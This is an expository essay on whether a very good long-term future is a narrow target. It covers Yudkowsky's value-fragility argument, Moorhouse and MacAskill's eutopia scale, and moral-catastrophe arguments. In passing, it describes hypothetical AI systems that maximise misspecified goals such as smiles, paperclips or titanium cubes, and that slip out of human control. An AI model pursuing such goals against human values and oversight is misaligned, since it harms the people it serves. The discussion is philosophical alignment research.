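# Is a Good Future a Narrow Target? Complex Values, Variety and the Difficulty of Specifying What We Want

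## What a narrow target means

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how hard it is to describe or reach a very good long-term future. Some think that good outcomes are a small target, because human values have many parts and a civilisation that leaves one of them out could lose most of what makes the future worth having. Others think that a wide range of futures would be good enough, or that nobody has to describe the target in full because machines and societies can learn what people value. Much of the dispute grew out of worries about which goals to give a powerful AI. It now also covers how much of its potential any civilisation will achieve if it survives this century and grows rich.

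A civilisation could find the most pleasant experience a mind can have and use every star within reach to run that experience over and over. Writers sometimes call this filling the universe with "hedonium", meaning matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible from given resources.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a future closer to what most people would ask for, which it calls common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

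The best feasible future is the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. Describing it requires taking a moral position. Someone who thinks that pleasure is the only good, and that more of it is always better, may conclude that the best feasible future is endlessly repeated bliss. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks such a future would be close to worthless. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he used a mind replaying one highly optimised experience until the end of time as an example of a future that had lost its value through a single omission. Many other people would rank common-sense utopia as the best feasible future, or close to it.

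Part of this disagreement is about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think a person's wellbeing depends only on how good or bad their conscious experiences are. Preference-satisfaction theorists think it consists in getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists also count goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, whether or not they add to anyone's pleasure.

At present these theories rarely conflict in practice. Money, schooling and medicine tend to make people happier, get them more of what they want, and help them learn and keep friends. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard this agreement as a contingent fact about today's world, and a footnote to *No easy eutopia* compares it to curve fitting, where many functions can pass through the same few points but differ widely elsewhere. Endless bliss is very different from the familiar cases on which the theories agree.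 A hedonist can be content with it, but an objective-list theorist would object that the beings have no knowledge or friends. A preference-satisfaction theorist has to ask what those beings want, which may be whatever their designers made them want.

### Threshold, distribution and aim

Whether the target is narrow depends on how good a future has to be to count as a hit, how likely different futures are, and whether anyone is trying to reach the good ones. People who leave these unstated can argue even when their claims are compatible.

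Moorhouse and MacAskill give the value 1 to a best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They give the value 0 to extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A mostly great future has at least half the value of a best feasible one, and a near-best future has at least 90%. They also call a near-best future "eutopia", from the Greek for "good" or "well". They avoid "utopia" because Thomas More built it from Greek parts meaning "no place" and it still suggests unattainable perfection. The cut-offs are for convenience, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.55, which makes a future mostly great, adds exactly as much value as a rise from 0.10 to 0.20.

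Most people would probably first apply a lower bar, which is whether the future is acceptable, somewhere they would be glad for their descendants to live. This bar has no agreed number. The same spread of futures can offer a wide target at the acceptable level and a tiny one at 0.9, so it matters a great deal which bar a writer means. Yudkowsky claims that a future cut off from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth", which puts its value near zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most futures fall below 0.5 unless people make a serious effort to do better. A future below 0.5 can still be splendid to live in, so their conclusion could be true even if Yudkowsky's is false.

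How narrow the target is also depends on the probability distribution over futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill weight futures by how likely they are. Just counting conceivable futures would be a poor test, because almost any outcome worth naming is a tiny fraction of them. The notes to *No easy eutopia* describe a "pseudo-objective" distribution, meaning the probabilities that an observer much better informed than anyone alive would assign while still not knowing how chaotic processes will turn out. No one has access to these probabilities, so every claim about the target's width is partly a guess about them.

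The distribution also sets the top of the scale. Suppose a person thinks that more flourishing lives always make the world better, and then learns that humanity has a real chance of settling distant galaxies. Her 99.99th-percentile future becomes far larger, so common-sense utopia scores lower than it did before, even though the lives in it are the same.

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the width of the target on a distribution of futures that leaves out most deliberate aiming at it. They assume that humanity survives, and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes as such, whatever those turn out to be. A doctor who wants to cure malaria, or a family that wants a bigger house, can still try as hard as they like. The baseline excludes any extra effort by people who ask what would be best overall and then pursue the answer. If mostly-great futures are very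 unlikely on a moral view under these conditions (they suggest a probability below 1%), they call the view fussy and the target narrow. They call a view easygoing if such futures are likely on it.

A narrow target is one we are unlikely to hit without deliberately trying, so someone can accept that the target is narrow and still be hopeful. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the same series from the research organisation Forethought, uses aircraft as an example. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet flight is common because engineers set out to achieve it. Those trying need not be human; the notes to *No easy eutopia* allow for a society run by AI systems that work out the right moral view and act on it.

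### Measuring a future by gambles

To say that one future has half the value of another, one needs a unit, and happiness or population would beg the question against anyone who cares about something else. Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles, following the standard method that economists use to turn preferences into numbers. Take some future F and imagine having it for certain. Set against it a lottery that gives a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. At p = 0 the lottery is just extinction, and at p = 1 it is as good as things get. Somewhere between the two, for any F that lies between them in value, the lottery and F are equally good. That p is the value of F:

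v(F) = p exactly when F is as good as the lottery (best feasible future with probability p, extinction with probability 1 − p).

If eutopia is worth 1 and extinction 0, a lottery with probability p of eutopia and 1 − p of extinction has an expected value of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. So if a 50–50 gamble between the two is better than a future F, then F is worth less than half as much as eutopia. Futures worse than extinction have negative values.

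The method works only for moral views that rank every pair of prospects and whose rankings are not circular. The views must also satisfy continuity, which guarantees that a balancing p exists, and independence, which requires that mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison never reverses it. Some reasonable views don't meet these conditions, for instance because they treat certain futures as incomparable. *No easy eutopia* acknowledges in its notes that complete comparability is a very substantive assumption.

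A summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that gives a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. The summary acknowledges that intuition strongly favours the guarantee. On a scale where extinction is 0 and a best-case future is 1, anyone who shares that intuition must rate common-sense utopia above 0.1. Anyone who would also turn down a 50–50 gamble between the same outcomes must rate it at least 0.5, which makes it mostly great. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's view, however, one should prefer a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to a guarantee of any of many futures that seem truly wonderful.

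Moorhouse and MacAskill say "hope for" deliberately. The notes to *No easy eutopia* separate the judgement that a prospect is better from the judgement that anyone may choose it, because it might be very wrong to take large risks on other people's behalf. A reader who recoils from the gamble may therefore be objecting to someone staking everybody's life on a dice roll, which shows little about how good common-sense utopia is. But if the gamble still looks worse when nobody chooses it and it simply happens, that intuition is direct evidence against a low score. The intuition may be mistaken, since few people have any idea what the top of the scale would be like, but Moorhouse and MacAskill need strong arguments to overturn it.

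A low score also sounds worse than it is, because scores are fractions of the maximum. If the maximum is very high, even a very good future scores low. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned of a "missing mood" in his own framework, in that a future at a tiny fraction of the maximum sounds barren, even though its joy, freedom and discovery would be real and could dwarf all the good that humanity has enjoyed so far. As an illustration, if the world as it is now, continued indefinitely, scored 0.001, a future at 0.1 would be a hundred times better and still fall far short of mostly-great.

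### Complexity, fragility and narrowness

People often conflate three claims. Value complexity is the claim that what people care about cannot be compressed into a few simple rules. Value fragility is the claim that some small errors or omissions in the values steering the future would destroy most of its worth. The narrow target claim is that good outcomes make up only a small share of the futures likely to occur without special effort.

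Complexity is about how long a description has to be. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky says that a finite message could describe every judgement a person would make, but that it would not be short. We can't infer from this how many futures are good. A pleasant city takes volumes to describe, from its drains and bus routes to the habits of its people. Yet there are thousands of different pleasant cities, and most small changes to any of them leave it pleasant, so something complex can still be a broad target with very little fragility.

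Endlessly repeated bliss is the opposite case. One sentence can describe it, apart from the details of how to produce the experience, but a civilisation is very unlikely to devote every galaxy it can reach to a single experience unless someone decides that it should. For a hedonist who thinks this is the best use of the universe, value is simple but the target is still narrow. People who reject the complexity of value in the hope that a simple ethics will make the future easier to get right can therefore end up with a harder target than they started with.

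Fragility is also different from narrowness. If a house lost its oxygen, everyone inside would die, so the value of a home is extremely fragile with respect to oxygen. Homes with oxygen are still common, because nothing in ordinary building removes it. Fragility concerns what happens if an error occurs, while the width of the target depends on how often such errors occur. Yudkowsky claimed only that more than one possible omission would be fatal, and he granted that not every omission would be. To get from complex values to a narrow target, one has to show that some of the many parts are indispensable and that a civilisation left to itself would probably lose one of them.

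### Ways of fixing a goal

Specification means setting what a system or a society should aim at. The most literal way to do this is to write the goal down, as a legislator drafts a statute or a programmer codes an objective. Complexity causes the most trouble for this method, because the writer has to think of every part of the goal and include it.

A second method is to point at the goal with examples. Barnett quotes a 2017 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation where Yudkowsky works, that illustrates this with pictures of cats. Programming a rule that identifies cats in images is implausibly difficult, but a system can learn to identify them from labelled pictures. The agenda proposed that machines might learn human values from data in the same way. The length of the full description then matters much less, because no person has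 to write it. But the examples have to be good, and what the system learns from them has to hold up in situations they don't cover.

One can also build a process that finds the goal. Barnett quotes a passage from Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, about a formula that would take in all available evidence and return what people truly value. Such a formula could plausibly be much shorter than the values it returned, just as the rules for running an election are shorter than an account of what every voter wants. According to the passage, nobody had offered a formal version that survived criticism by 2017. Societies can attempt something similar without a formula. According to the *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill wants people to work towards "viatopia", a temporary state from which society could guide itself to a near-best future, and to put off committing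 to any narrow picture of what that future contains. But a process can fail in its own way, and Moorhouse and MacAskill include among their possible catastrophes a generation that locks in its values before thinking them through.

### A short chronology

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky concluded that a future must inherit human values in detail to be worth much, relying on his earlier blog posts for most of the supporting argument. Katja Grace questioned this in 2019, doubting that a small error would make the future worthless. She also suspected that a machine trained on data would make milder mistakes than a person listing human values. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones fairly reliably when asked, and that this was evidence that identifying human values is easier than MIRI had made it sound.

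In August 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay shifted the discussion from machines with the wrong goals to rich and free societies that might still miss most of the value they could have achieved. MacAskill's draft *The Saturation View* (Forethought, April 2026), based on work with Christian Tarsney, proposes a theory of value in which each additional near-copy of a good experience adds less to the world than the last.

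## The case that human values are complex and fragile

Two years after his 2009 blog post, Yudkowsky put the argument to AI researchers in a short conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), and a longer version, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. He was answering two common reactions to the problem of giving a superintelligent machine good goals. Some people propose a simple design they think will work. Others reply that constraining our creations is undesirable or unnecessary. Yudkowsky thought the problem could be solved, but not with a simple design. Machines would have to learn human values in detail and inherit them as a basis for further reflection.

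In outline, the argument of the post and the papers is this:

1. People value many different things for their own sake, and these don't reduce to one another.
2. Evolution produced those values by accident. A different history would have left us wanting different things.
3. Other minds need not share our values, however intelligent they are.
4. Valuable things come about only if something that values them acts to bring them about.
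5. Some human values are indispensable, in that without one of them the rest are worth almost nothing.
6. So if the values steering the future lack one of those parts, the future will contain almost nothing of worth.

The fifth step is easy to overlook because Yudkowsky supports it mainly with examples. But even if the first four steps are all true, a future missing one value could still be pretty good.

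### Many values from one process

To show how many things people value, Arbital's *Complexity of value* reproduces a list by the philosopher William Frankena. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, friendship, fairness, freedom, peace, achievement, adventure and a good reputation. One objection is that people want some of these as a means to other things. Freedom makes people happier, for example, so perhaps happiness is all that matters.

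The reply is to consider what a much more powerful agent would do with the same goal. A weak agent that cares only about happiness might well give people a little more freedom, because that is the best it can do. A powerful one could produce more happiness in other ways, such as making many brains and setting each to maximum happiness, and would no longer need to give anyone freedom. Anyone who thinks this outcome lacks something doesn't value freedom only as a means to happiness.

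*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex. Many of our values serve other values, so a machine that understands this can infer some from the rest. For example, people can predict that others would want to avoid a catastrophe nobody has ever mentioned, because it would wreck things they care about more deeply. Such inference shortens the list of things we have to tell a machine, but it helps much less with the things people want for their own sake, which are the ones Frankena listed.

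The evolutionary step explains why there should be a list at all. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but people don't care about that as such. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky points out that before the 20th century nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly a measure of how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. We feel no instinctive horror of condoms, and our brains don't check whether sex is likely to produce a child before making it pleasant. Selection gave us a collection of separate wants, each of which tended to help our ancestors reproduce, and we now have those wants whether or not they help.

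If that is where our values came from, a mind with a different origin has no particular reason to share them. Sympathy is an example. People partly understand others by imagining themselves in the same position, and then often feel what they think the other person feels. The *Rationality Reading Group* summarises Yudkowsky's view that most artificial agents would treat other minds as complicated systems to predict or optimise, and would feel nothing on their behalf. He also doesn't expect most of these agents to share human boredom, though others expect any capable mind to seek some novelty.

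### Three things a future could lack

*Value is Fragile* imagines minds that have inherited almost everything people care about, and removes a single item from each.

Without boredom, by which Yudkowsky means the desire not to do the same thing over and over, human values would lead to one optimised experience replayed endlessly. Each moment might be as good as any moment could be, with someone there to enjoy it, but everything that depends on one moment differing from another would be gone. Nobody would learn anything, get to know a friend better or finish a project. Someone who measures a life by adding up its moments could therefore see no loss in this future.

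Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that knows which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something real. It feels as if it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things, and the friend doesn't exist. Yudkowsky says such a mind has become its own "experience machine", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for an imaginary device that could give a person any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. Even boredom doesn't protect against this, because the mind can feel that it is meeting incredible novelty when it isn't.

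The last mind, by contrast, values discoveries and all the rest but not subjective experience, so it becomes a machine that makes genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Truth and variety survive, but there is no one for whom the future could be good or bad. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this is possible, because consciousness still confuses him to some extent.

The three cases don't have equal support. Hedonists and most of their opponents will agree that a universe without consciousness is worthless, but hedonists can deny that anything is lost when a mind replays its best experience or enjoys an imaginary friend. The universe without consciousness is the case with the most agreement about value, but it is also the one Yudkowsky is least sure could happen.

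Yudkowsky grants that some omissions would be harmless. A civilisation that lost all interest in perfume, for example, would be only slightly worse off. But he doesn't list such cases or estimate how many there are compared with the fatal ones.

### Complexity as length of description

The technical notion behind "complex" is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Write U for some fixed general-purpose computer, p for a program, |p| for its length in bits and x for the object:

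K(x) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = x.

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, since no way to produce them is much shorter than copying them out. The complexity of human values is the complexity of whatever a machine would need to tell good outcomes from bad ones without consulting people further. According to Arbital, Frankena's list would not fit into one page of code.

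This measure ignores how long a program takes to run, which leaves a loophole. A very short program might pick out human values by simulating entire evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled us. Running it would take an impractical amount of computing power and would mistreat everyone in the simulations. Arbital therefore limits the claim to methods that would be both practical and acceptable for developers to use.

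One argument for expecting human values to need a long description comes from counting. There are 2^8000 different strings of 1,000 bytes, but only about 2^7920 strings of 990 bytes or fewer, so at most about one 1,000-byte string in 2^80 can have a description at least ten bytes shorter than itself. Arbital gives the share as fewer than 1 in 1,024, which is correct but a much looser bound. If human values resemble a typical string, we shouldn't expect a clever principle to compress them.

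But this assumes that human values resemble a typical string. The motions of the planets also look complicated, yet a few equations describe them. The counting argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a simple principle behind human values, but we still need the evolutionary story to give us a reason to think that no such principle exists.

Arbital contrasts values with knowledge of facts. Selection for tasks our ancestors faced, such as finding fruit trees and avoiding poisonous snakes, produced brains that later worked out general relativity. This was possible because learning facts has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. If values have no similar core, a machine that answers several moral problems well may still fail on an unfamiliar one.

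### Why short formulas fail

"Maximise happiness" sounds like a complete instruction because the listener supplies so much of its meaning. A thought experiment on Arbital describes someone trying to explain worthwhile happiness to a machine that supplies none of that meaning. The machine first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a person living in a simulation. When the teacher explains that relationships should be real, the machine asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds new information, so the explanation keeps getting longer.

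People have seriously proposed such formulas. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, for example, wanted to base superintelligent machines on recognising human happiness in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Magical Categories*, he quotes Hibbard's indignant reply that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would not mistake a molecular picture for a person.

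Hibbard is right that this mistake looks stupid for such a capable machine. But better recognition wouldn't fix the goal, because a machine that counted only genuine smiles on living human faces could still maximize them with drugs or surgery. On the LessWrong page for the longer 2011 paper, one reader quoted a comment that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, since even Hibbard had complex goals in mind when he wrote of keeping people happy. If so, Hibbard agreed that the goal is complex, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a machine would pick up the parts Hibbard hadn't stated.

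It may be impossible to state all of our values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that most of them are implicit, so people can't list them even when they try. It gives the example of King Midas, who considered wealth a core value, took gold as its most concrete measure, and asked that everything he touched turn to gold, without thinking to make an exception for food.

Another reader, commenting on the Arbital article, doubted that the exact degree of complexity matters much in practice. The reader argued that even if everybody were certain they wanted only to produce as many diamonds as possible, nobody would be ready to commit irrevocably to one specification of that goal. The reply was that the degree of complexity does matter, because developers need to know how hard it is to give a machine even a modest instruction, such as painting all the cars pink without going on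 to fill the galaxies with pink cars.

### Nine digits out of ten

A long description is not necessarily fragile. Yudkowsky explained fragility with a comparison in a 2011 paper, quoted in Issawiki's *One wrong number problem*. If you dial nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, you may not reach someone who is 90% similar to him. Arbital gives a similar example, in which an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes up 1,000 bytes and a machine has 950 of them. The machine might achieve none of the possible value rather than 95% of it, for instance because the missing bytes required a conscious observer.

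The comparison with telephone numbers illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it. Telephone numbers are arbitrary codes, and people with neighbouring numbers have nothing special in common. With many other descriptions, the effect of an omission depends on what the missing part does. Leaving one ingredient out of a recipe often makes the meal slightly worse, but leaving the yeast out of bread ruins it.

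### What "not the same experience over and over" includes

Near the end of *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky briefly describes a good civilisation. Its sentient beings would have enjoyable experiences that "aren't the same experience over and over again" and that are tied to something beyond pleasant inner feelings. The beings would also learn, discover and choose freely. He adds that some of the details behind this description are in his posts on Fun Theory, his name for the study of what would make life worth living for people whose technology could give them almost anything.

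A machine couldn't obey the phrase about repetition just by forbidding repeats, because people are glad to hear a favourite song many times and to have breakfast with the same person for fifty years. Making each experience differ from the last wouldn't be enough either. A mind that thought about the number 1, then 2, then 3, and so on forever would never repeat itself, but its life would be no better for it.

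Feeling that things are new can't be enough, because someone who relives the same day and forgets it every night would find each morning fresh. It is also unclear whose experience must vary. A trillion people could each live through the same wonderful day once without any of them repeating anything.

New experiences may also need to be challenging. The *Rationality Reading Group* summarises a Fun Theory post, "High Challenge", in which Yudkowsky compares life with video games and argues that making either easier isn't always an improvement. Endless effortless surprises could therefore satisfy a rule against repetition and still lack what people want from novelty.

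So a phrase of a few words depends on ideas about memory, identity, effort and truth, each of which also needs explaining. This is good evidence that values are complex but weaker evidence that they are fragile, because a civilisation could get several of these details somewhat wrong and still be a very good place to live. For example, it might repeat itself more than we would like or make life a bit too easy.

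### The cosmopolitan's objection

Yudkowsky expects some readers to find this view parochial. Such a critic can imagine a galactic civilisation of beings quite unlike us who find great value in their own goals, and thinks it bigoted to bind the future to human prejudices.

Yudkowsky says he would be delighted with such a civilisation, even if he couldn't understand its pleasures, goods or aims. He disagrees with the critic about what happens if nobody tries to bring it about. The critic has pictured conscious, varied beings who enjoy things, and has left out the possibility of an unconscious machine that turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips. A critic who thinks that outcome is worse is already using a standard to compare the two. The wish for a strange and varied future is itself a value that only some humans hold and that a paperclip maximiser would lack, so letting go of human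 values means letting go of that wish too.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, makes a similar point in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate but doesn't need future minds to share that preference. He also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and alien minds to have satisfactions of their own. These broader wishes are still our values, and other minds won't necessarily share them. An ant queen doesn't become fond of us because we hope she fulfils her desires.

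This is a good answer to anyone who would hate the paperclips. It is less convincing to someone who believes that moral truths exist independently of human brains and that other intelligent minds could discover them. Yudkowsky claims that the standard for improvement is physically represented "in our brains, and our brains alone". A moral realist can accept that we know the standard through our brains and still deny that only we could know it.

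The reply also creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky's own position. If he would welcome beings whose lives he could never understand, a good future needn't inherit most human tastes. It seems to need only a few general features, such as consciousness, enjoyment, variety and contact with reality, which is much less than "detailed reliable inheritance" suggests. Yudkowsky can answer that each of these features is far more complex than it looks, as his Fun Theory is meant to show. The disagreement would then be about how precisely a future has to get those few features right.

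### Testing the steps

The argument is partly empirical and partly philosophical. There is strong evidence that humans evolved and that selection left us with many separate wants. It is a philosophical question whether everything on Frankena's list is really valuable or only pleasure is.

The claim that other minds need not share our values can be conceptual or empirical. Conceptually, nothing in the idea of intelligence seems to rule out a brilliant mind that cares only about paperclips. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* goes further and says that a random artificial general intelligence is very unlikely to maximise human values. But developers train AI systems, largely on human writing, rather than picking minds at random, and how much of our values these systems acquire is an empirical question.

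The claim that valuable things arise only if something aims at them is false as a general law, even on Yudkowsky's own account, because evolution produced love and curiosity without aiming at either. The claim is more plausible for a future in which one powerful agent controls all the available matter and uses it for its own ends, since valuable things would then have little chance to arise by accident. It is less clear how much of the argument holds if power remains spread among many agents.

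The fifth step depends on judgements about value. Yudkowsky claims only that more than one omission would be fatal, and his three examples are enough to show that to anyone who shares his reactions. They don't show that small errors in general are fatal. He chose them because they are disastrous, so we can't use them to estimate what share of possible errors would be as bad. Each example also leaves out a value entirely. A mind that cared about novelty a fifth less than we do would make a different kind of mistake, and probably a much milder one. Katja Grace's doubts about fragility begin from this difference between omitting a value and getting it slightly wrong.

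"Small" is also ambiguous, because an error can be short to write down but enormously important. Consciousness might take up only fifty bytes in a thousand-byte description, but on most moral views nearly everything else depends on it. The byte example relies on such an error.

How much is lost by leaving out one part of value depends on how the parts combine. Suppose ten units of resources can be divided between two goods, a and b. A machine designed to maximize only a will put all ten units into it. If total value is the sum a + b, the result is 10, which is as good as any other division. If total value is the product a × b, the result is 10 × 0 = 0, when an even split would have given 25. Leaving out b is therefore ruinous under the product but harmless under the sum, although both formulas have the same two parts and are equally long.

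*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* uses the same distinction to argue that complex values can lead to simple futures. If values add together, an agent with every human value may still put all its resources into whichever one gives the best return. Consciousness seems more likely to multiply other values, because discoveries that nobody experiences seem to be worth nothing, but freedom or beauty might only add. Mathematical work has found conditions under which leaving out one attribute always leads to catastrophe, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds others under which catastrophe can occur even when every attribute is included.

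### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the book's central prediction is that building superhuman AI will by default end with humanity losing control of it. The book's *Resources for Chapter 5* says that the chapter, "Its Favorite Things", considers several hopes about what such an AI would do, including that it would discover that the right thing is to help everyone flourish.

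The online supplements return to the themes of the 2009 post. In *Won’t it realize that its goals are boring?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that makes as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. They say it would not feel boredom by default, and that if it did, different things would bore it than bore us. The AI was never trying to have fun, so it isn't mistaken about how to have it. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* lists related hopes that they reject, such as the idea that any sufficiently smart AI would be conscious, would therefore care about pain and joy, and would come to feel empathy for others.

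*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* also repeats the reply to the cosmopolitan. It endorses the idea of one day building minds that surpass humanity, but calls wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". It adds that a superintelligence won't necessarily be conscious in the ways that matter.

The emphasis has shifted since 2009, however. *Value is Fragile* considers minds that have almost all of human value but lack one piece, whereas the supplements describe an AI with "its own weird mix of motivations", which may have little in common with ours. A prediction about that kind of AI depends much less on the fragility claim. If a machine cares only about titanium cubes, its future will be bad even if a future guided by human values with many small errors could still be good.

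In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a reply to the book, the economist Robin Hanson objected that its argument proves too much. Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries and will presumably keep changing, so if every departure from present values were bad, our descendants' values would be bad too. One reader agreed, and contrasted catastrophic breaks with gradual change, in which each generation inherits wisdom from the last and adapts it.

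Yudkowsky's 2009 post partly answers Hanson's objection. He accepted that people can abandon old rules, provided that a higher standard they already hold gives them a reason to. On that view, our descendants may have very different values without losing anything important, as long as their reasons for changing come from values like ours. Hanson's objection is strongest where cultures change without such reasons, through fashion, competition or chance.

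## The case that most pleasant futures fall far short of the best

The futures in Yudkowsky's examples lack something that most people would miss at once, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about losses that the people living in the future might never notice. They imagine an opponent, the easygoing liberal, who wants people to live as they choose and doesn't much mind what they choose. This person thinks wealth and freedom are nearly enough for a mostly-great future, and common-sense utopia has plenty of both. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that such a civilisation could still make a moral mistake that getting richer wouldn't correct, and so miss out on much of the value it could have achieved.

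### Mistakes that whole societies missed

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid ranks based on birth. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that these arrangements came from prevailing moral beliefs, not from a shortage of resources, and that often not even the victims found them obviously wrong.

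The philosopher Evan Williams argued from such cases in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that we probably have serious moral blind spots too. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, but they congratulated themselves on being civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice. Williams grants that this was real progress, but says the Romans had no idea how much more was to come, and that we don't either.

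Williams also argues that a society's practices could be horribly wrong in many distinct ways, so the society may well be making at least one such mistake even if each one seems unlikely. If there are twenty possible mistakes, each with an independent 5% chance of being real, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

In this example, the chance of catastrophe is an alarming 64%, but the other 36% of societies make none of the twenty mistakes. That is too many for the target to count as narrow under Moorhouse and MacAskill's suggested threshold, a probability below 1%. The probability of avoiding every mistake would fall that low if each of the twenty had a probability of about 21%, or if there were about ninety mistakes at 5% each. Each mistake would also have to be bad enough to lose half the achievable value.

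Williams uses "moral catastrophe" to mean serious, large-scale wrongdoing, while Moorhouse and MacAskill use it to mean a large loss of value, which need not be the fault of many people. They think we are living through one now. Farming makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year, and they say this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. People who don't care about animals can usually point to another catastrophe. Opponents of abortion can cite the more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Most religious views imply that the majority of people follow the wrong faith or none. Cosmopolitans, who think that people's moral importance doesn't depend on nationality, can cite the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases.

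The easygoing liberal can accept most of this. A footnote to the essay supports her with the analogy of a person who has severe chronic pain but is otherwise satisfied with life. That person's life may be going badly now, but a cure would put a nearly ideal life within easy reach. Wealth and technology might do the same for a world with preventable diseases and factory farms. Common-sense utopia also rules out most of the historical wrongs by definition, since people in it aren't allowed to harm others. History is good evidence that people overlook terrible things, but it doesn't show whether a society without slavery, war or poverty would overlook something equally important. To make that case, Moorhouse and MacAskill have to say what such a society might overlook.

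### Four mistakes a contented society could make

A common-sense utopia might be too small. A galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a flourishing solar system, at least on moral views that count every good life. Nobody in the smaller civilisation would feel the lack, because adding people elsewhere wouldn't benefit those already alive, and the people who never existed couldn't object.

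It is also hard to know how to weigh the number of people against how well each of them lives. Suppose the same resources could support either a billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or a trillion people with a wellbeing of 2 each, where any life above 0 is worth living. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, so the small population is worth 100 billion, only 5% of the large one's 2 trillion. Critical-level views count how far each life exceeds some positive level and subtract any shortfall. With a critical level of 5, the small population is worth 95 billion and the large one is worth minus 3 trillion. On either view, choosing the wrong population would lose most or all of the achievable value, even though every life in both is worth living.

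The length of lives matters too. A civilisation might run most of its minds on computers and shut each one down after a single task. On a critical-level view, a mind that was always happy could still make the world worse, because its short life contained too little wellbeing to reach the critical level.

Digital minds raise their own moral problems. In *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay in the series, MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because digital beings could reproduce much faster than people, use less energy and live where human bodies would die. If people owned them as they now own software, they might suffer. They might also be happy but far less happy than they could have been, which would be an enormous loss if they made up nearly the whole population. On some views, they would be gravely wronged even if they loved their work, either because owning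 a being with moral status is wrong or because switching one off is a death.

All of this could happen without protest. The owners would be rich, and MacAskill expects AI companies to train their systems not to ask for rights so that they can keep owning them. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who works for Forethought, doubts in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026) that people would seek moral advice on such matters, since nobody did before building the first factory farm. The blogger puts the odds of a near-best future at about one in ten.

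Giving digital beings full equality isn't a safe choice either, because digital voters would soon outnumber human ones and decide nearly everything. Someone who thinks human values are distinctively important might regard the resulting world as almost worthless, even if its voters were very pleased with it.

A civilisation that can design new kinds of beings has to act on some theory of wellbeing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that choosing the wrong one could be catastrophic. Hedonist leaders might fill the universe with endless bliss when an objective-list theory is correct. But if hedonism is correct, leaders who build a world of scholars, artists and friends would waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. We couldn't detect the mistake by asking the inhabitants, because they would be content in either world. The leaders could divide the resources equally between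 the two kinds of life, but with more than two theories to accommodate, each would get less than half.

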